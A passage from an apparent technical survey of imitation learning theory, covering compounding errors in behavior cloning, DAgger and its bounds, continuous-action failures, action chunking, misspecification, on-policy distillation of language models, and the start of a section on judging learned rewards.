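| At the first step of every episode, never later | 1 | 100 |

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the random case to explain the quadratic growth. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. The last row of the table reaches the bound exactly.

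Errors can also accumulate when no single one is fatal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a labeling task in which the predictor reads its own previous output. Its formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01, compared with 1 if someone always supplies the correct previous output. The formula fits a task in which one error makes every later label wrong until another error cancels it.

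### DAgger and the price of a wrong action

The same paper by Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects labels where the learner goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.
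5. Keep the policy from whichever round does best in validation.

DAgger's bound is μHε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. The recoverability constant μ is the largest number of points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. For example, μ = 1 if the robot can drift toward the curb but the driver can always bring it back with the loss of one point, and μ = 100 if a wrong turn at the start of the route can drop the robot into a canal.

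The proof compares a series of runs in which control passes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. In the first run, the expert controls all 100 steps. In the next, the learner controls step 1 and the expert the other 99, and so on until the learner controls everything. Consecutive runs differ only in who controls one step. The learner and the expert disagree at that step with some probability, and a disagreement loses at most μ points because the expert controls the remaining steps. Adding up the 100 differences gives a bound of μHε. With ε = 0.01, this is 1 point for μ = 1, 5 points for μ = 5, and 100 points for μ = 100, which is no better than the bound for cloning.

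The formulas are less directly comparable than they look because ε means something different in each. A learner's own path may include situations where the right action is harder to predict than anywhere on the expert's path. The full theorem also adds a constant to the loss, and its finite-sample version needs on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) episodes.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A human supplied the steering, and the policy was a linear function of the pixels in a small image. With ordinary cloning, more demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because most of the human's laps looked alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each (about 1,000 steps), and never fell after 15. For μ = 1, the finite-sample theorem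 requires something like a million laps, so the bound could suggest trying DAgger but could not guarantee this result.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policy covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. This rose to 3,030 when the expert kept some control in the early rounds, which added more varied situations to the training data. On handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word one character at a time, cloning got 83.6 percent of characters right and DAgger 85.5 percent. A wrong character changes only a small part of the next input, so errors have less chance to spread.

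These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of corrections. Foster and colleagues later pointed out that such experiments usually did not test whether the choice of training loss mattered, and Ross and colleagues did not use the logarithmic loss in any of their tests. The policies were also linear, and a linear function of pixels is unlikely to match human steering exactly, no matter how many laps the human records.

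### What practitioners adopted

Foster and colleagues list reports from 2013 onward of benefits from interactive correction, including work on drone flight, self-driving and robot parkour. Li and Zhang write in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) that an autonomous driving system often starts with recorded demonstrations and then learns from short segments in which an expert corrects it. This is looser than DAgger, in which the expert labels every situation the learner visits.

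Plain behavior cloning nevertheless stayed dominant, mainly because access to experts during training is often expensive or impossible. Language-model pretraining, for example, is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. Its experts are the people who wrote the training text, and nobody can ask them how they would continue a sentence that a model has started badly.

The classical analysis also gave practitioners a way to think about failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself. It recommends checking the training choices, the number of actions the policy commits to at once, and whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy meets in use. It also calls for complete trial runs of the task, because demonstrations can contain mistakes and mix the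 styles of several operators.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

The classical analysis bounds the per-step error rate by about log(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplies by H to bound the share of episodes in which the learner departs from the expert. The demonstrations can bound that share directly, which removes the factor of H.

Assume that the expert is deterministic and that some candidate matches it exactly. Consider a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a share ρ of the expert's episodes. It can fit all n demonstrations perfectly only if none of them is such an episode, which has probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or at most e^(−ρn). The probability that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π|e^(−ρn), which equals δ when ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, a clone that fits every demonstration departs in no more than that share of episodes. Each such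 episode costs at most R, the largest possible return, and therefore

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the earlier 500-step example, with a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound falls from 420 to 0.84 with the same data, assumptions and method.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for cloning with the 0-1 loss, which counts disagreements with the expert. Their main theorem covers the logarithmic loss, which also applies when candidates choose actions at random. For a deterministic expert in Π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

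$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; 8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the 500-step case, the bound is 7.0. If the only reward is 1 point for a correct final answer, the bound is 0.014 at any horizon. With dense rewards, where every step can earn a point, R can be as large as H, so the bound grows linearly with H, as DAgger's does when μ is constant.

The proof has to deal with the problem that motivated DAgger, which is that the expert and the learner encounter different situations. Suppose one policy acts while an observer records, at every step, what the other would have done, and ρ is the share of episodes in which they disagree at least once. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is the same whichever policy acts. The probability of an episode with agreement at every step is the product of the environment's transition probabilities and both policies' probabilities for the actions taken,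 so exchanging the policies only reorders the product. The number of errors per step does not have this symmetry. A clone may err once on the expert's path when the expert acts, and 99 more times after leaving that path when the clone acts, but ρ counts one bad episode in both cases.

The rest of the proof connects ρ to training. Minimizing the logarithmic loss over all steps is the same as choosing the candidate that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. For such estimates, a standard result limits the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over entire episodes, a measure of how much they differ, to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. When the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times this squared distance. Multiplying 2, 4 and R gives the 8R in the theorem, whose logarithm also contains an extra 2.

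### Why a true bound gave a misleading ranking

Each half of the classical argument is tight on its own, but in different situations. In some problems the error per step is about log(|Π|/δ)/n, and in others a policy with error ε loses RHε. The per-step error can stay that high when the departures are concentrated in rare episodes that the demonstrations happened to miss, as in the first row of the table above. A policy that departs once in every episode, as in the last row, loses the full RHε, but a single demonstration would expose it.

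In Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss, one policy errs with probability ε and loses about εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would not choose that policy. After one demonstration, cloning loses nothing on this example.

For over a decade, researchers treated a ranking of two upper bounds as a ranking of two methods. The bound for cloning was correct, and it showed that a low error rate alone cannot guarantee a good return, but it did not show that a clone trained on n demonstrations must lose as much as the bound allows. A developer who paid for corrections only because μH is smaller than H² could, under the bound's own assumptions, have prevented the same loss at the same rate with more demonstrations.

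Foster and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss is not the whole explanation, since the 0-1 loss achieves a similar rate if training minimizes it exactly. But the 0-1 result is fragile, because if training leaves an average error of ε_opt per step on the demonstrations, the learned policy can lose as much as RHε_opt in reward. With H = R = 500, one remaining mistake per 10,000 steps could reduce the reward by 25 points. For the logarithmic loss, the corresponding term is proportional to Rε_opt, with no factor of H. Part of this difference arises because ε_opt is then the excess loss summed over an episode instead of averaged over its steps. The logarithmic loss has clearer practical advantages, because gradient descent can minimize it directly and it handles experts who do not always act the same way.

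### What neither method can avoid

Showing that corrections would not do better requires a lower bound, and Foster and colleagues construct one with two situations, two actions and two candidate experts. In the robot example, suppose one episode in n starts on ice and stays there for all H steps. On ice, one of two actions earns a point at each step, and only the expert knows which. A wrong action loses a single point, so μ = 1, the most favorable case for DAgger.

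For large n, there is a 37 percent chance that none of n training episodes starts on ice. The learner then has to guess what the expert would do there, and if it guesses wrong, it loses H points in every later episode that starts on ice. Averaged over both possible experts, the loss is about 0.18H/n. Letting the learner question the expert doesn't help, because it can ask only about situations it reaches and cannot choose to start on ice. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm, with or without corrections, loses at least a constant times H/n on some problem of this kind. This lower bound scales with H and n in the same way as their upper bound for dense rewards.

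Interaction can still help on some problems, despite the theorem. In a variation, Foster and colleagues add a situation that the expert never visits but that reveals which expert is the true one. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few episodes, however long they are. DAgger gains nothing from the added situation because it follows its current policy rather than seeking out information.

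### One network or one per step

The bound for cloning is independent of the horizon H only if log|Π| does not grow with H. This is a reasonable assumption when the same network acts at every step, because what it learns about a situation at step 3 also applies at step 80. A developer who trains a separate network for each step has to learn H rules, which makes log|Π| about H times as large. With dense rewards, the bound is then quadratic in H again.

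Rajaraman and colleagues studied experts who may use a separate rule at each step, with a finite set S of situations. Their clone copies the expert's action wherever the demonstrations show one, so it can err only in situations that no demonstration reached at that step. With n demonstrations, its expected error rate is at most 4|S|/(9n), and multiplying this by H², where H is the number of steps, bounds the loss. For 20 situations, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 8.9 points out of 100. If the expert uses one rule throughout and chooses between two actions, Foster and colleagues' bound for the same data is 1.4 points.

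When the learner uses a separate rule for each step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a matching lower bound that holds even when the learner can question the expert during training. In their worst case, every wrong action leads to a state where the learner can earn no more reward and learn nothing from the expert's answers. The constant μ is then close to H. If mistakes are recoverable, DAgger helps in this setting because its bound has μ in place of R. For R = 100 and μ = 5, that makes the bound 20 times smaller. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all applied work on imitation learning shares parameters across steps, so these results apply directly to few developers.

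An accurate simulator can also reduce the loss. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose loss grows as H^1.5 instead of H² when the learner knows how every action changes the situation, though not the rewards. For a 100-step task, this is a reduction by a factor of 10. The method splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in situations that appear in the first half. In other situations, it chooses actions so that simulated episodes visit situations about as often as the second half of the demonstrations do. Finding the best such policy exactly may take too much computation, but an approximate solution still has a guarantee.

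### Experts who vary their choices

Human experts rarely act identically in identical situations. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here σ² is the variance in the value of the expert's chosen action within a given situation, summed over the steps of an episode. A driver who alternates between two equally good ways around a puddle adds nothing to σ². If the driver's random choices differ in value, the first term usually dominates, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

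Leaving out constant factors, the first term is 2.0 points on the 100-point sidewalk task with σ = 50, a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations. If no single choice changes the expected return by more than 1 point, σ is at most √H, or 10, and the term falls to at most 0.41. A developer could therefore gain more from asking demonstrators to handle the critical decisions the same way than from collecting somewhat more data.

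Foster and colleagues show that the slower rate is unavoidable in general, even with corrections. When rewards are dense and the expert is inconsistent enough, the required number of demonstrations again grows like H². Rajaraman and colleagues had found a rate close to 1/n for stochastic experts with a finite set of situations, but their result concerns the average over possible datasets, where clones that happen to outperform the expert offset clones that fall short.

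### Longer tasks in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested whether the loss grows with the horizon by training clones on episodes of different lengths. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at approaching enemies. The experts were trained neural networks that always took their most likely action, which made them deterministic. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly.

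Foster and colleagues varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return did not change. With R fixed, the classical bound grows tenfold over that range, while the new one stays the same. For a given number of demonstrations, the measured loss was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as episodes grew longer in BeamRider. They suggest that longer demonstrations contain more data, since one with 500 steps gives ten times as many examples of the expert's behavior as one with 50. An upper bound allows for this improvement but does not predict it.

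The language experiment gave a less favorable result. A small GPT-2 transformer with 6 layers had to complete strings containing three kinds of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The loss increased with H, even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, which means log|Π| has to grow. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices also increased with H. In a simple driving game, both the loss and this product rose only mildly.

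That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nagarajan and Kolter had already shown that measures based on weight norms can grow while test error falls. The result also limits what a developer can conclude from the theorem. "Horizon-independent" means that length does no harm by itself, but many real tasks become more complicated as they get longer.

A comparison of training losses supports the qualification about the 0-1 loss. In Walker2d and the driving game, cloning with squared error did about as well as cloning with the logarithmic loss. In BeamRider, cloning with squared error failed to learn even from 500 demonstrations, which Foster and colleagues suspect was a numerical or tuning problem. During a Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, the logarithmic loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the clone's return. Under squared error,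 policies with nearly the same held-out loss had quite different returns. The result for the logarithmic loss is more encouraging than the warning in *Physical AI*, but the Walker2d expert was a single deterministic network, not a group of people with different habits.

### Counting labels instead of episodes

These experiments varied task length and did not compare cloning with DAgger. Interactive methods still often outperform cloning in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage to noisy experts, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to learners that cannot represent the expert's policy. Another reason applies even when the expert is noise-free and the learner can represent its policy. The theorem measures data in episodes, but a developer may pay for each label.

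In the ice example, an expert who labels all H steps of an icy episode gives the same answer H times. One label would have been enough. Li and Zhang built an algorithm on this idea, called STAGGER. It runs the current policy, picks one situation at random from the episode, asks the expert about that situation alone, and updates the policy before the next episode. For a deterministic expert in Π, the loss after N labels is at most

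$$\mu H\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

This resembles DAgger's bound, except that N counts single labels, while n in the earlier formulas counts episodes with up to H labels each. If a correction costs C times as much as one step of a recorded demonstration, the developer could record CN/H demonstrations for the price of N corrections, and the bound for cloning would be about RH log|Π|/(CN). Corrections therefore have the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 20 for a task with R = 100 and μ = 5.

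Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, with a deterministic network as the expert. Both methods used the logarithmic loss, so the difference between them cannot come from the choice of loss. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or outperformed cloning on several of the tasks, and its advantage was largest on the harder ones. However, STAGGER has to run a new episode for every label, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a physical robot.

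A developer who already has demonstrations can combine them with expert corrections. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER first discards every candidate that contradicts a demonstration, then spends the remaining budget on corrections. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for either source alone. They also construct a problem in which the combination needs far fewer labels, because the demonstrations bring the learner close enough to good behavior that the corrections cover situations that matter.

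## Recognizing when imitation errors compound

The horizon-independent bound for cloning assumes that the clone can choose exactly the expert's actions in most episodes, and that some candidate network matches the expert (realizability). The first assumption fails for a robot that sets a steering angle, because the angle is a real number that the clone will rarely match exactly. The second fails when the network lacks the expert's memory or visual information. In both cases the loss can again grow with the length of the task, and more demonstrations may do little to reduce it.

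### Continuous actions

A clone choosing among four buttons can press the same one as the expert, but a clone setting a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider an expert whose action is a function of one number between 0 and 1. After n examples, a learner's average error can be as small as about 1/n while its probability of choosing exactly the expert's action is still zero. The clone then departs from the expert in every episode, so the bound is vacuous however many demonstrations the developer collects.

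Tiny differences would do no harm if their effects faded. In an exponentially stable system they do fade, because the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this kind of stability both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. They construct a family of tasks in which a clone can come within ε of the expert on the demonstrations. Even so, for every training method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, some task in the family causes a loss of at least

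$$\min\left(1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon,\ \text{a fixed cap}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε falls like 1/n, doubling the number of demonstrations makes up for only 14 more steps.

The theorem places conditions on the policy but not on the training method, so it covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that know the reward, as long as they learn only from the demonstrations. Adding random noise to the actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every situation.

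### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version, the state has two coordinates, x and y, which should both be zero. Both systems settle there if left alone. In system 1, x would grow by half at every step, but an interaction with y pulls it back. In system 2, ignoring the effect of y, x changes sign and shrinks to 0.875 of its size at every step.

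The demonstrations of this behavior all start with x at zero. In both systems the expert responds to y in the same way, by canceling its effect on x. A clone that copies this response removes the interaction that kept system 1 stable, so the clone must also correct x directly. If its correction is a times x, every step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. Errors shrink in system 1 only if a is below −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is above −0.125. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes errors grow by 19 percent per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 41 steps.

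The initial error comes from a separate set of demonstrations, in which the expert follows a curve that the clone can only approximate. A policy that did nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert. A learner that knew which system it was controlling could pick a suitable value of a.

### Ways out

Under action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without looking at new observations. In a stable system, errors fade during each chunk instead of feeding back into the next action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking reduces compounding in such systems without changing the demonstrations. This argument requires stability. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system can be unstable when left alone, any method that learns only from demonstrations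 can lose on the order of 2ᴴε, up to a cap, whatever kind of policy it returns.

Diffusion policies generate an action by refining random noise, so their randomness can depend on the situation, which can help keep errors from compounding. Suppose every step multiplies the error x by either 2 or −2, and the learner does not know which. A smooth, deterministic policy can do no better than let the error double, which takes it from 0.001 to more than 1 in ten steps. A policy that adds or subtracts 2x at random eliminates the error half the time and quadruples it otherwise. After five steps, the chance that any error remains is 1 in 32, and if the loss cannot exceed 1, its average never rises above about 0.03. For a broad class of smooth random policies, however, the worst-case loss on long tasks still falls more slowly with data than the error on the demonstrations does.

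The developer can also change the data. If the demonstrations include some small errors in x, they show how the expert corrects those errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, a smooth clone's loss grows at most linearly with H, even if the system is unstable without control. Developers can produce such data by adding noise while the expert acts, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* also gives a guarantee for this approach.

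In a simulation of the stable system from the proof, errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with squared loss. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved them further. Random actions beat every learned policy over long runs because their errors, though large at first, did not accumulate. As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its loss in complete runs rose. Selecting a checkpoint by held-out error would therefore have picked one of the worst. This system was built to be difficult, however, and Foster and colleagues did not see errors grow with the horizon in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

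### Compounding or forgetting?

Robot developers often credit chunking, which means executing a sequence of actions without checking new camera images, with reducing compounding errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation against another, that chunking helps because policies lack memory. Human experts remember what they have been doing, while a typical robot policy receives only the last one or two images. If the expert pauses during a demonstration, a policy imitating the pause cannot tell from two images how long it has lasted, and may never move again. Executing a longer sequence gets the policy past the pause.

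The researchers trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two images and varied how many of those actions the robot executed before predicting again from new images. In the main simulated task, the robot picked up a table leg and screwed it into a tabletop. With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions worked best. With demonstrations from a program that used only the two latest states, executing one action at a time worked best. When the researchers added hidden plans and pauses of hidden length to the program, executing several actions at a time became useful again.

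Two further experiments on this task tested directly for compounding errors. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden behavior, executing four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that compounding errors matter when data are scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the results shifted only slightly in favor of shorter execution. Zeng and colleagues then used a variant of DAgger in which a person marks where a failed run went wrong and the expert demonstrates a recovery from that point. Three rounds of 40 corrections changed the relative performance of the execution lengths slightly for the program without hidden behavior and not noticeably for the one with it. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but some robots still repeated their alignment movements without ever inserting the leg. Corrections from an expert with hidden plans contain the same ambiguity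 as its demonstrations.

Longer histories helped more. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden behavior, policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 percent success, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with two images. This improvement alone does not establish the cause, because a policy with a memory can also infer from its recent actions which of two systems it is controlling. The comparison of experts is stronger evidence because it changed only the demonstrations. In an earlier experiment on another task, long execution helped even when the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too little data or the expert's success rate of about 70 percent explains the difference.

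### Misspecification and the next-token barrier

A policy that receives two images cannot represent an expert with a longer memory, so the policy class is misspecified. Training can make the problem worse by choosing a poor policy from that class when a much better one is available.

Suppose developers train a model to imitate an expert's 500-token answers, which end in "yes" or "no". The expert always answers a given question the same way. One candidate model matches the expert in 99.9 percent of answers but assigns a probability of only a tenth to each of the expert's tokens in the remaining 0.1 percent. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.001 × 500 × log 10, or 1.15. A second candidate matches the expert everywhere except the final word, which it chooses by a coin flip, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training selects the second candidate even though the first is better, and more data only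 makes that choice more certain. With 50-token answers, the first candidate's loss would be 0.12, and training would select it.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by the factor that multiplies the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the expert, computed over complete sequences.

| Training method | Factor in the worst case | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logarithmic loss | At least on the order of H, and infinite in some cases | None; this is standard practice |
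| Any loss that adds up over tokens | At least on the order of H | The limit remains even with unlimited data |
| Learning in blocks of K tokens | About H/K | Data and computation grow steeply with K |
| Comparing complete sequences | A constant | The optimization is impractical |

Suppose the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, H is 500 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a factor of 1 allows a loss of up to 0.01, and a factor of 500 allows up to 0.22. Blocks of five tokens would reduce the 0.22 to 0.10.

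The ρ-estimator, the method that compares complete sequences, tests each candidate against its strongest rival and limits how much any one sequence can affect the comparison. In the example above, each of the rare bad answers would count for at most 1, instead of adding 1,151 to the loss, so the method would choose the better candidate. But finding the strongest rival for every candidate is far harder than minimizing an ordinary loss.

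More computation can therefore reduce the factor, but only up to a point. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce it to a constant, even for simplified language models with fixed features. A factor such as √H remains possible in principle. Their block method works for those simplified models when the vocabulary has two tokens. A developer can also use the computation for a larger network, which may reduce the distance that the factor multiplies.

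The barrier for token-by-token losses in general has an important weakness, because in the tasks used to prove it, the best candidate's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ. For 500 tokens, even a 500-fold increase would leave an error far too small to observe. The result for the ordinary logarithmic loss does not have this weakness.

### Walking with limited eyesight

In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues studied misspecification in simulated walking. They trained experts on the simulator's full state, then trained policies to imitate those experts from only the last three images. The tasks involved a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid, with horizons from 50 to 450 steps. Even after the researchers scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusted for the average error in predicting the expert's actions, the loss from cloning grew strongly with the horizon.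 DAgger's loss grew less, probably because it learned to recover from mistakes.

This contrasts with Foster and colleagues' results in similar tasks, where the clone could match its expert exactly. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than sampling error. The evidence is suggestive, but the two studies differ in other ways. Song and colleagues used squared error on continuous actions, the setting of the exponential lower bound. Training the same clone with and without the full state would test their conclusion more directly.

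Their theory gives a reason why limited eyesight can do more harm over time. Suppose an observation is misleading with probability δ at each of H steps. In a deterministic environment, earlier observations soon reveal the true state, so a student that uses the whole history loses only about δ in total, however large H is. In a random environment, earlier observations may reveal nothing about the current state, and the mismatch can reach the order of δH. With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the total is about 0.01 in the first case and can be near the maximum of 1 in the second, ignoring constants.

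Changing the expert can reduce the mismatch. In tasks with random motor noise, Song and colleagues trained some experts with more noise than their students would face. Students of these experts earned substantially more reward on the humanoid and modestly more on the dog. Training with noise favors experts that act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two states makes a smaller mistake.

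### On-policy distillation

For language models, another model can serve as the expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates an answer and a teacher, usually a stronger model, assigns a probability to each token given the student's preceding text. If the student gave a token probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the training signal is log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39, and the student becomes less likely to choose that token in that context. On average, this training reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student is from the teacher on text the student generates.

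On-policy distillation descends from DAgger. In both, the learner acts and an expert gives feedback on the situations the learner reaches. Unlike in DAgger, the teacher supplies probabilities instead of correct actions, and each round normally uses fresh answers instead of adding to one growing dataset. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all used the method.

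On-policy distillation can still fail on long tasks, and many researchers blame compounding errors. They worry that early errors lead the student to write text so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher's scores become unreliable. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) cites findings that teacher guidance weakens as the student's text gets longer, and that instability starts at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones.

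Zhang and colleagues tested whether the late tokens are necessary. They trained small models on math problems, using either complete answers or only the first part of the maximum length. One student trained on complete answers reached an average accuracy of 54.8 percent after 29.7 hours. Training it on the first quarter gave 55.0 percent in 10.2 hours, and on the first tenth, 53.3 percent in 5.3 hours. Another student reached 74.1 percent with the first tenth and 73.0 percent with complete answers. These results are consistent with late scores being unreliable, but also with late scores being accurate and redundant.

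### Teachers that can finish what they cannot score

If the student's errors lead to situations the teacher can't handle, the teacher should also fail when it takes over. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested this with a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student in three text environments. They selected turns, from the fifth onward, where the untrained student differed most from the teacher, and had the teacher try to finish the task from each one eight times.

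| Environment | Student's success from these states | Teacher's success from the same states | Lost states that a takeover rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher could often rescue the task, so the compounding-error account is at best incomplete, but the table does not refute it. Average success rises by only 4 to 9 points, and eight attempts give the teacher several chances to succeed by luck. When the teacher starts an episode from the beginning, it succeeds in 63 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 34 percent of WebShop tasks, well above its results after taking over from the student. The gap may come partly from having fewer turns left and partly from the student's mistakes.

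Zhao and Yu propose that the teacher's token scores are shortsighted. Looking in one more cupboard may be reasonable at each step, but an episode ends after 30 turns, or 15 in WebShop. When the researchers put a successful takeover in the teacher's context, the probability it gave to the student's hedging and searching words fell by 6 to 17 percent, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the student's other words. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these scores without seeing the takeover. Students trained with this copy outperformed those from three competing methods in all 12 combinations of model and environment, beating the best competitor by an average of 12.8 points. In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter student reached a success rate of 81.9 percent, compared with 65.8 percent under ordinary distillation and 58 to 62 percent under the competing methods, which try to keep training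 where the teacher is reliable. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is consistent.

Long answers can also fail when training fully optimizes its objective. Di and colleagues analyze a student that minimizes its average reverse KL divergence from several teachers, one of which can represent the student's starting model. The ideal student gives each answer a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, so it favors openings after which the teachers agree. For example, if two teachers agree completely after a wrong opening but their next-token distributions overlap by 0.99 after the right one, then over 500 tokens the right opening's weight relative to the wrong one falls by a factor of about 150.

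A student may also copy a mistake directly. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20 percent of answers. With reverse KL, students that almost never made this mistake did not acquire it within 42 training steps, but some students that already made it in as few as 0.1 percent of answers did. With forward KL, which trains the student toward the teacher's own choices, the error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points. This mistake does not come from accumulated errors, although it looks like a failure to finish a long output.

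### Varying length, data and model size

A developer can separate these causes by changing the task length, the amount of data and the model size one at a time. Each experiment needs to measure the error on held-out demonstrations and the loss in complete runs, with rewards scaled so that the largest possible return stays fixed.

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many steps | Loss stays about the same | Errors do not compound |
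| Twice as many steps | Loss grows by a factor of 1.4 to 2 | Misspecification, or a task that gets harder with length |
| Twice as many steps | Loss grows tenfold or more | Unstable feedback with continuous actions |
| Twice as many demonstrations | Loss falls by 30 to 50 percent | Sampling error |
| Twice as many demonstrations | Loss barely changes | Misspecification or misleading feedback |
| More training or data | Held-out error falls but loss rises | Unstable feedback, or a loss function that favors the wrong candidate |
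| Larger model | Loss falls after extra data failed to help | The smaller model could not represent the expert |
| Larger model | Loss barely changes | Missing inputs or misleading feedback |

These growth factors are rough guides. When the horizon H doubles, a loss proportional to √H grows by a factor of about 1.4, and a loss proportional to H doubles. Growth of 5 percent per step makes the loss about 11 times larger between steps 50 and 100. All three losses flatten out as they approach the maximum, so the developer should choose horizons at which the policy still performs fairly well.

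The developer can separate compounding from the other effects of length, such as extra training data and a more complex expert, by training one policy on full-length demonstrations and recording its loss over the first 50, 100 and 200 steps of the same runs. If a larger model does not help, the developer can next vary the history the model receives. For a distilled language model, the developer can also let the teacher take over from the student's worst states. If the teacher usually finishes the task, the developer should look at the scores before the length of the training answers.

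## Judging whether a learned reward is accurate enough

Developers who have no expert to imitate, or who want a policy better than the expert, can train against a reward model. Before training, they can measure the reward model's error on held-out judgments, but they have to decide whether it is small enough. A low error can be misleading, because training may favor replies that rarely appear in those judgments.

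### What a test set leaves open

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, find problems with each of the obvious ways to check a learned reward. One is to average the numerical difference between the learned and true rewards. This difference can be very large even when both rewards rank all policies identically, as happens if one is the other multiplied by 1,000. It can also be tiny when the rankings are reversed, as happens if both rewards are close to zero and one is the negative of the other. A test set measures accuracy only on the distribution it was drawn from. Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its true reward is a more direct test, but it requires a training run, and a poor result may be due to the optimizer instead of the learned reward.

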